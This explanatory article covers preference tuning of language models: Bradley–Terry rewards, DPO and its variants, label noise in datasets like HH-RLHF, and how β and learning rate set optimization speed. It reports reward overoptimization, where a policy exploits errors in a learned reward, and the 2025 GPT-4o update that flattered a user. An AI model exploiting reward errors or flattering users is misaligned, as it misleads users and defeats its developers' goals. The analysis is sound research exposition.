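# Optimization speed and overfitting to noisy, finite preference data

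## Preference data, training losses and ways of optimizing harder

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after pretraining has taught it to continue text and worked examples have taught it to answer requests. It changes which answers the model tends to give, using a dataset in which people or other models compared two answers to the same prompt and picked one. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the original ChatGPT.

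These datasets are finite, and some of their labels are wrong. Training a model modestly toward the recorded choices usually improves it, but optimizing harder also makes it fit mistaken labels, wins that happened by chance, and high scores for responses that hardly anyone compared. How hard developers can safely optimize depends on the number of labelled comparisons, n, how many of the labels are wrong, and which responses the comparisons cover.

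### One preference pair, from prompt to label

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For example, the prompt might be a long Reddit post that needs a short summary. A model writes two summaries, and a rater compares them and picks one. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained models on 64,000 human choices of this kind, between summaries from several different models.

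Preference labels leave out much of the information in human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes rating forms with five or eight grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better"; the eight-grade form doesn't allow a tie. Early developers who collected such grades still reduced them to a binary label before training. The label is also only relative, since both summaries may be bad. It usually records one person's choice, so if 80% of people would pick the first summary, one honest rater in five will produce the opposite label.

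Many current preference datasets use no human raters. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, a strong model scored several responses to each prompt, and the builders paired the top-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, so a label is correct only if the larger model wrote the better response.

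### From labels to a reward

The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the reward gap:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A reward gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the higher-reward response is preferred, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%, but no finite gap gives 100%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities. The model cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

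A reward model is a language model with an extra output that returns one number per response. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average over the n pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the fitted preference probabilities approach the true ones as n grows, but at realistic n they are rough. Zhao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on the Reddit comparisons, and it agreed with 71% of the human choices in a validation set. Lambert writes that the most common practice is to train reward models for one pass through the data, because further passes overfit.

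### From a reward to a policy

A policy, in this literature, is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. Simply maximizing the learned reward would send the policy wherever the reward model gives its highest number, sensible or not. So the standard objective charges for distance from the reference policy π₀, the model before preference training:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

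The expectation is over responses sampled from π, the policy being trained. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π/π₀) over these responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A line of algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000, and an error of one point in the learned reward has the same effect.

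Nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z(x), so developers long approached π* by reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward:

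r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is β times the margin

Δ = log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)),

which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Putting βΔ in place of the reward gap in the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

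−log σ(βΔ).

The policy now also serves as its own reward model. Each pair's margin Δ starts at 0, and training pushes it up with a weight proportional to σ(−z), where z = βΔ is the scaled margin. The factor σ(−z) falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at z = 2, but never reaches zero.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) worried about that last property in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, and the dataset holds three comparisons of the two. There is about an even chance that all three labels agree. If they do, the observed rate is 100%, the reward gap that fits it is infinite, and the policy that minimizes the loss never gives the losing response, whatever β is. In a toy problem with three responses and one label per pair, DPO ended up always giving the overall winner at every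 regularization strength they tried. They expect RLHF with a separate reward model to suffer less in practice, because reward models tend to underfit such extreme preferences.

Their alternative, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which has a finite target for the margin:

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

SLiC, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the preferred response leads by a fixed amount δ:

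max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)),

plus a term that rewards probability on a chosen target response and so holds the model near its starting point.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the three methods in one notation, as different penalties on the scaled margin z: log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for DPO, (z − 1)² for IPO and max(0, 1 − z) for SLiC. (Their β for IPO is twice that of the original paper.) All three penalties approximate a count of misordered pairs, so preference tuning is a classification problem and has the same overfitting problems. Because IPO's target margin is finite, a model with zero IPO loss can still rank a pair the wrong way round. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) includes a proof that this happens when the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability.

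### Ways of optimizing harder

Optimization pressure is how hard a developer pushes a policy toward a learned preference signal. There are five common ways to raise it.

- Train for more steps.
- Use a larger learning rate, so that each step changes the model's weights by more.
- Lower β. This makes distance from the reference policy cheaper, and in DPO it also means that the policy needs a larger Δ to express the same reward gap.
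- Make more passes, or epochs, over the same pairs. This is a poor substitute for new data: when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models for four epochs instead of one, the quality of the optimized output did not change, while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially.
- Raise N in best-of-N sampling. Here the developer leaves the weights alone, draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

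Best-of-N looks different from the other four, but its output distribution also comes close to the reweighted policy π* as N grows, provided that rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) cites this result from earlier work.

Researchers usually compare such different methods by plotting KL divergence from the reference policy, which works well within one method but poorly across methods. In best-of-N, KL grows at most logarithmically with N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. At N = 1,000 this bound is 5.9, but the true value can be far lower. If the model has only two equally likely responses, for example, KL never exceeds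 log 2, or 0.69. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps and reached a much higher value than in best-of-N for a comparable gain. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without adding optimization. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms. According to Lambert, KL was still the most popular way to constrain RLHF in 2026, a use that does not require comparing methods.

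### Three failures that look alike

When a developer optimizes a model too hard, the learned reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. At least three different faults can cause this, and it helps to ask what would fix each one.

One fault is that the model fits wrong labels, such as those produced when a rater misclicks or a machine judge picks an answer because it is longer. Correcting those labels would fix this fault.

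Optimization can also exploit errors in the reward estimate where data are thin. Even if every label reflects the annotator's real preference, some responses appear in so few comparisons that their estimated reward depends mostly on chance or extrapolation. Optimization then favours the responses whose rewards happen to be most overestimated. More comparisons of those responses would fix this.

The remaining fault is a goal that was misstated from the start. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts that it told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". If raters sincerely prefer flattery, their labels record that preference correctly, so cleaner labels would not help and more labels would only teach the model to flatter better. This serious problem is therefore separate from noisy or finite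 data.

People often conflate mis-stated goals, wrong labels and thin data. Lambert, for instance, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting by saying that in overoptimization the metric "was never quite right", which describes a mis-stated goal better than it describes thin data. Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that the distinction matters. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. So there were no wrong labels, and the gold reward was the goal by definition. Yet when policies were optimized against smaller reward models trained on those labels, the learned reward eventually kept rising while the gold reward fell. Thin data and the limits of the smaller models were enough to cause this divergence.

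Gao and colleagues also worked out how much harm plain noise can do. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then a gain of one point in learned reward brings, on average, a true gain of

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise makes optimization less effective but never makes the results worse. The decline they measured must therefore have another cause, and they mostly blame responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Noise can also cause a decline if it breaks the formula's assumptions, for instance by being much larger for some responses than for others, as is normal in a finite dataset.

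### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. The reference policy gives A, a vague answer, 60% of the time, B, a clear and correct answer, 38% of the time, and C, a rambling answer, 2% of the time. The true reward is 1 for B and 0 for A and C.

The dataset has plenty of comparisons between A and B, so the reward model learns their rewards accurately. C is rare and appears in only three comparisons, all against B. It should win each with probability 27%, but it wins two. This happens by chance about 16% of the time with honest raters, and a single reversed label can also cause it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits two wins in three is log 2, or 0.69, so C gets a learned reward of 1.69, the highest of the three.

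Under best-of-N, the exact probabilities from Beirami and colleagues are 0.6ᴺ for A, 0.98ᴺ − 0.6ᴺ for B and 1 − 0.98ᴺ for C. Because B has a true reward of 1 and A and C have 0, the average true reward equals B's probability.

| N | A | B (= true reward) | C | Learned reward | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
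| 7 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 2.52 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.69 | 3.86 |

At first, extra samples mostly make the output less likely to be A, which the reward model rightly scores low, and true quality more than doubles. By N = 7, the output is almost never A. Beyond that, more samples mainly raise the chance that at least one is C, which is always selected over B. The learned reward rises in every row, but from N = 48 true quality is lower than with no selection.

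Lowering β in the KL-regularized objective has a similar effect. B's share peaks at about 0.71 near β = 0.45, then drops to 0.37 at β = 0.2 and 0.02 at β = 0.1. If C had won one of its three comparisons instead of two, its learned reward would have been 0.31, B would have ranked first, and B's share would have risen toward 1 under either method.

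## How noisy preference datasets are

Papers on preference tuning often report that 20–40% of labels are noisy. That range mostly measures how often two judges disagree, not how often a label is wrong. The distinction matters because the number of comparisons needed rises steeply with the share of wrong labels. A dataset with 20% of its labels reversed needs about 3 times as many comparisons as a clean one, and a dataset with 40% reversed needs about 25 times as many.

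### Where the noise comes from

Some labels are simple mistakes. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) re-examined part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of chat replies that crowd workers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. In one conversation, a user calls board games a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The recorded label favours a reply that just talks about board games over one that suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. The usual model of such mistakes is a constant flip rate, where every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, whatever the prompt and responses. Careless labelling fits this model too. A rater who picks at random on a tenth of the pairs adds 5 percentage points to ε, because half of the random picks are right.

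Other labels are close to coin tosses because the responses are about equally good. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give an HH-RLHF example in which a user wants help with a running routine, and both replies merely ask what kind the user has in mind. Annotators also have to guess when both replies are bad and the form has no option for that. For such pairs, Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, use a flip probability that grows as the reward gap shrinks:

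P(label reversed) = σ(−gap/ω).

At ω = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, so reward-model training already accounts for the reversals. A larger ω makes choices more random, but with enough data it only divides all the fitted rewards by ω. A constant flip rate distorts rewards more, because it limits how one-sided the labels can get. With ε = 0.1, a true reward gap of 0.4 is fitted as 0.32, while a gap of 4 is fitted as 2.05.

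*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) adds a noise model for labels that come from a reward model. It adds a normally distributed error to each response's reward, and the label prefers the response with the higher noisy reward. Labels are again most likely to be reversed when the true rewards are close. But if each response's error is fixed, querying the same reward model again gives the same wrong label.

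Machine judges also make errors that depend on visible features of the pair. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 fell for the padding 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. When the team swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. These judges are long out of date, but a constant flip rate would be the wrong model for any judge with such habits. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, instead treat the dataset as a mixture. With one source of bias, the observed chance that a response wins is

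(1 − ε) · (true chance) + ε · (chance under the biased judge).

In this formula ε is the share of labels that the biased judge supplies, some of which will be right. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, and a fifth of the labels come from a judge that always picks the longer one. The shorter answer then wins only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of comparisons, so the longer answer appears to be preferred, and collecting more labels this way makes that wrong conclusion look more certain. Flipping labels at a constant rate can't reverse the majority as long as the rate is below 50%.

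Noise also varies between labellers, so a fuller model gives each labeller j a separate flip rate εⱼ. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Excluding labellers with poor agreement did not help. Estimating a rate for each labeller requires several people to label the same pairs and a record of who labelled what.

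Annotators may also want different things, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question. Even when everyone is careful, sampling error can make the less popular response win if each pair has only a few labels.

### How often annotators agree

OpenAI made several of the early measurements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its training labellers had passed a screening test, but they agreed with each other slightly less often than a held-out group of unscreened labellers did. Among later benchmarks, *RMB* (2024) used student annotators, and *HREF* (2024) collected four labels per pair from graduates with high approval ratings.

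| Source | Whose labels | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | authors and labellers | 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labellers | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | training labellers; held-out labellers | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| HH-RLHF, cited by Wang and colleagues | researchers and crowd workers | about 63% |
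| Zheng and colleagues | mostly graduate students | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
| *RMB* | students | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness |
| *HREF* | online annotators | 67% overall, 60–74% by type of task |

Two benchmarks from late 2025 measured agreement on grading tasks using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two labels are equally common, κ = 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to a κ of about 0.45. *Judge's Verdict* reports an average κ of 0.80 between people on 1,994 items. In *PRBench*, experts checked whether answers to professional questions met each item of a rubric, and their κ was 0.59. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that people agree more on whether an answer contains something than on which answer is better. Two of the three machine judges in *PRBench*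 agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other.

Turning agreement into an error rate requires an assumption about where the disagreement comes from. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability ε. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = (1 − ε)² + ε², which rearranges to 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)².

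InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement then gives ε ≈ 0.16, well below the 27% disagreement rate. The 63% agreement for HH-RLHF gives ε ≈ 0.25 if researchers and crowd workers are equally error-prone, or 0.37 if the researchers are always right. The real error rate could be lower, since some disagreement is a matter of taste, or higher, since annotators who share a bias agree on wrong answers.

One result allows a rough test of this model. For a subset of the summarization data, taking the majority label of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers and researchers made independent errors equally often, agreement would have risen to 78%. If all the disagreement had come from coin-toss pairs, with everyone agreeing on the rest, voting would not have raised agreement. The error model therefore fits fairly well. But agreement rates alone can't distinguish it from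 a world without errors in which, on every pair, 83% of people sincerely prefer one summary and 17% prefer the other, because both predict exactly the same numbers.

### Where the 25–30% and 20–40% estimates come from

The usual estimate for HH-RLHF is that somewhat more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the examples in a different order. For every pair, they took each model's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one, and averaged the ten differences. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the label.

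To check this, the team sorted validation pairs by average gap and had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. This is decent evidence that the lowest-ranked group contains many reversed labels, but weaker evidence that 25% of the whole dataset is wrong, because that figure comes from a vote among models that learned from the same data and can share mistakes. HH-RLHF also combines labels for two different goals, so a model that has learned to score harmless replies higher may flag a label as wrong when it correctly records the more helpful reply. The upper end of the estimate, 28–30%, is the rate at which an AI judge disagreed with the dataset's labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler list this disagreement as noise.

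The 20–40% range comes from the same paper by Gao, Alon and Metzler. They define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, for example the choice of a domain expert. But the table they base the range on combines disagreement between people, between AI judges and people, and between reward models and dataset labels.

The table's only entry for human annotators is 19–37%, attributed to crowd workers in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Those annotators were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng's team counted as experts. The range comes from subtracting agreement rates of 81% and 63% from 100%, and the 37% includes cases where one person called a tie and another picked a winner. The questions came from a benchmark for evaluating chatbots, so the range doesn't describe a training set.

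Later papers dropped these details. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an observed noise level of 20–40% for both human and language-model annotators. Some papers also use "noise" more broadly. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) includes pairs with a poor prompt or two poor responses, even if the label is right.

### Disagreement without error

Random variation in annotators' choices could produce much of the range, even if annotators made no mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated annotators who prefer the higher-scored response with probability σ(gap/ω), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores from a large reward model. They tuned ω to reach a given share of labels that contradict that model's ranking. On chat replies, a share of 30% required ω = 1.06. On summaries, 20% required 0.9 and 25% required 1.25. So annotators who followed the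 Bradley–Terry model exactly, at ω = 1, would contradict the reward model's ranking on almost 30% of chat comparisons and between 20% and 25% of summary comparisons. The comparison isn't perfect, since the reward model was trained on human labels, and any mistakes in them would have shrunk its reward gaps.

Yeh and colleagues examined why annotators disagree. Among pairs on which their own annotators had low agreement, they attributed 37% of the unreliability to different thresholds (how bad a flaw has to be before it counts), 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions such as what to see in San Diego, and only 2% to mislabelling. That 2% probably understates how common mislabelling is in the whole dataset, because new annotators tend to agree with each other that an obviously wrong label is wrong, so the pair doesn't end up in the low-agreement group.

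How evenly people split between two responses is useful information for a reward model. If 60% of people prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 95/5 split gives a gap of about 2.94. Both splits produce the same majority label.

Taking a majority vote before training can therefore make labels look cleaner while making the rewards less accurate. If 60% of voters prefer one response, it wins a three-person vote 65% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.61 instead of 0.41. As the panel grows, its win rate approaches 100% and the implied gap grows without limit. Training on single votes avoids this problem only if the model can pool many similar pairs to recover the 60/40 split.

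Binary labels record which response an annotator preferred, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes recovering some of this preference strength from indirect signals, such as how quickly the annotator decided. It uses these signals to rank comparisons by strength within groups, such as the labels from one annotator.

### What one reward model learns from people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. It proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random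 pairs and a model flexible enough to fit any reward function.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though most annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the data, it would rank A first.

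Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 units of value on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples. They also show that the reward model does get this ranking right if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response.

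One study used HH-RLHF to test the effect of conflicting instructions on real labels, because annotators labeled one half of the dataset for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Reward models compared pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply 4% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The study also trained models that predict a spread of rewards for each response instead of one number. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% on the combined data. The drop shows that these models can detect a conflict in the labels without being told which instructions the annotators had.

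Such conflicts don't show up in an ordinary reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues' ten models gave the two running-routine replies almost the same reward. The average gap was 0.003, and it varied little between models. Across the dataset, the gap varied most between models for pairs at the extremes of the range and least for pairs in the middle. A gap near zero can mean that people have no strong preference or that they are split between strong, opposing preferences, and comparing several ordinary reward models will not necessarily show which.

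### What reversed labels cost

Suppose a fraction p of honest labels would favour response A, and labels flip at a constant rate ε. The observed fraction in favour of A is

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flips therefore multiply the gap between A's probability of being preferred and 1/2 by 1 − 2ε. Liang and colleagues prove that when the flip rate is constant, DPO's best fit reproduces the distorted probability.

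The random error in an average of n labels, meanwhile, stays at about 1/(2√n). To keep the same ratio of signal to random error, √n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε), and n by

1/(1 − 2ε)².

| ε | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 100 |

For a 60/40 pair, about 100 clean labels put the lead two standard errors above zero. At ε = 0.25 this takes about 400 labels, and at ε = 0.4 about 2,500. The formula is an approximation for fairly close pairs. It understates how many more labels noise requires for lopsided pairs, where clean labels barely vary. At a 95/5 split, ε = 0.25 multiplies the number of labels needed by 17, though such pairs need very few to begin with.

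Treating the disagreement rate between annotators as their error rate ε overstates the effect of label noise. If annotators make independent errors at the same rate ε, their agreement rate A satisfies (1 − 2ε)² = 2A − 1, so the noise factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² equals 1/(2A − 1). For InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement, this factor is 2.2, but using the 27.4% disagreement rate as ε gives 4.9. For the 63% agreement on HH-RLHF, the two calculations give 3.8 and 15.

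The formula can also help decide whether to collect several labels per pair. At ε = 0.25, a majority vote of three lowers the flip rate to 16% and the factor by which noise increases the number of pairs needed from 4 to 2.1, but it uses three times as many labels per pair. If new pairs cost no more than repeat labels, it is more efficient to label more pairs once each. But a dataset with only one label per pair can't be used to measure how often its annotators agree.

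## What sets the speed of preference optimization

A mislabeled preference pair does more harm as training increases its margin Δ, so the harm depends on what makes the margin grow quickly and what makes it stop growing. Some ways of speeding up training only reach the same policy in fewer steps, while others move the policy further, which makes wrong labels do more harm.

### The two roles of β

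The DPO loss for one pair is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is

−β · exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) = −β σ(−βΔ).

Because of the minus sign, gradient descent raises Δ. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the fitted probability of the opposite label, so updates are largest on pairs that the policy ranks against the label, and they shrink as the policy's ranking moves toward the label. The β in front scales every update. Before training, Δ is 0 for every pair and the gradient is −β/2, so halving β halves the first step.

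Inside σ, β determines how clear a preference a given margin represents, because the fitted probability of the recorded preference is σ(βΔ). At β = 0.1, a margin of 22 means that the preferred response would win 90% of comparisons. At β = 0.01, the same margin means it would win 55%, and a 90% win rate requires a margin of 220. For a given margin, a lower β therefore amounts to assuming noisier labels.

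*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β, the coefficient in the DPO loss, combines the strength of the KL penalty with the randomness of annotators' choices. If λ is the coefficient on the KL penalty and annotators choose a response with probability σ(gap/ω), where gap is its reward advantage over the alternative and a larger ω means more random choices, then β = λ/ω. λ and ω cannot be estimated separately from preference labels, so a developer who changes β may be changing the strength of the penalty or the assumed noise.

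Most variants of DPO multiply the gradient by the same factor of β. In IPO, by contrast, the gradient at the start is −1/β, so a lower β makes the first steps larger.

### Where training stops

Developers usually expect a lower β to let the policy move further from the reference policy. That is true of the point where the loss is lowest, but real training stops short of it. Kruzhilov models this with a tolerance τ. Once the gradient on a pair is smaller than τ, further updates are negligible, whether because random noise in the gradients swamps them, the learning rate has decayed or the training budget has run out. Setting β σ(−βΔ) = τ and solving for Δ gives the margin at which training stops:

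Δ* = (1/β) ln(β/τ − 1).

If β is 2τ or less, the gradient starts at or below the tolerance, and the policy never moves. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Just above it, raising β increases the margin Δ* because stronger updates widen the margin further before they become negligible. Δ* peaks at 0.278/τ, when β ≈ 4.6τ. Beyond the peak, Δ* falls as β rises because the gradient becomes negligible at a smaller margin.

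Kruzhilov tested the rule by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is the gradient times the learning rate, with the same learning rate at every β. The policy moved furthest at β between 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006. The table compares the rule at that τ with margins on held-out pairs; a dash means there was no run at that β.

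| β | Δ* from the rule | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0028 | 464 | – | – |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 51 | – | – |

The rule predicts the shape correctly. Between β = 0.002 and 0.075, the measured mean stays at about a quarter to a third of Δ*. The mean is lower than Δ* because Δ* is a ceiling for one idealized pair, while real margins vary widely. The agreement is only a consistency check, since τ comes from the same runs. The policy also still moves in the dead zone. At β = 0.001, near the zone's upper edge, it moved further in KL than it did at β = 0.02.

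In Kruzhilov's model, doubling the learning rate halves the tolerance τ. This raises the margin Δ* from 424 to 867 at β = 0.002, but only from 51 to 58 at β = 0.1. A higher learning rate therefore saves steps and, especially at low β, also lets training build larger margins on every pair, including the mislabelled ones.

### Equal losses can hide different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A policy with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100 has the same loss, 0.313, as one with β = 0.02 and Δ = 50, although the first has moved twice as far on that pair.

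This happens in practice when a developer halves β and doubles the learning rate. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and with β = 0.02, using twice the learning rate for the lower β. After the first epoch, the two validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other. By the end, KL per token was 0.81 with β = 0.01 and 0.28 with β = 0.02. The policies were then tested on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for answer length, the β = 0.01 policy, which had moved further, won 49% of comparisons, and the β = 0.02 policy won 62%. A developer comparing only the validation losses could not have predicted this gap. The experiment does not show whether wrong labels or some other effect of moving too far caused it.

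The KL ratio was about 10 in a similar comparison on HelpSteer3 and between 1.8 and 3.1 on HH-RLHF. The losses also did not fully coincide on HH-RLHF, so the match is only a tendency.

### Separating the two roles

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it is zero at Δ = 0. The result is the centered-softplus loss:

(1/β) log((1 + exp(−βΔ))/2).

Dividing the DPO loss by β makes its gradient with respect to the margin Δ equal to −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The learning rate alone then sets the size of the first steps, and β only determines how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The stopping margin, where the gradient's magnitude falls to τ, becomes (1/β) ln((1 − τ)/τ). For τ below 1/2, this margin is always positive and decreases steadily as β increases. The loss also falls further when the policy moves further, so loss curves at different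 β no longer look alike.

For any β above zero, the new loss has the same minimum as DPO. Under SGD it also follows the same path if the developer multiplies the learning rate by β, so it does not by itself change how exposed the policy is to noise. Over eight paired runs on HelpSteer3, the length-corrected win rates were 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, not a significant difference. Unlike with DPO, lowering β at a fixed learning rate always moves the policy further. At β = 0 the loss becomes −Δ/2, so the push to increase Δ never weakens, and Kruzhilov found training less stable there.

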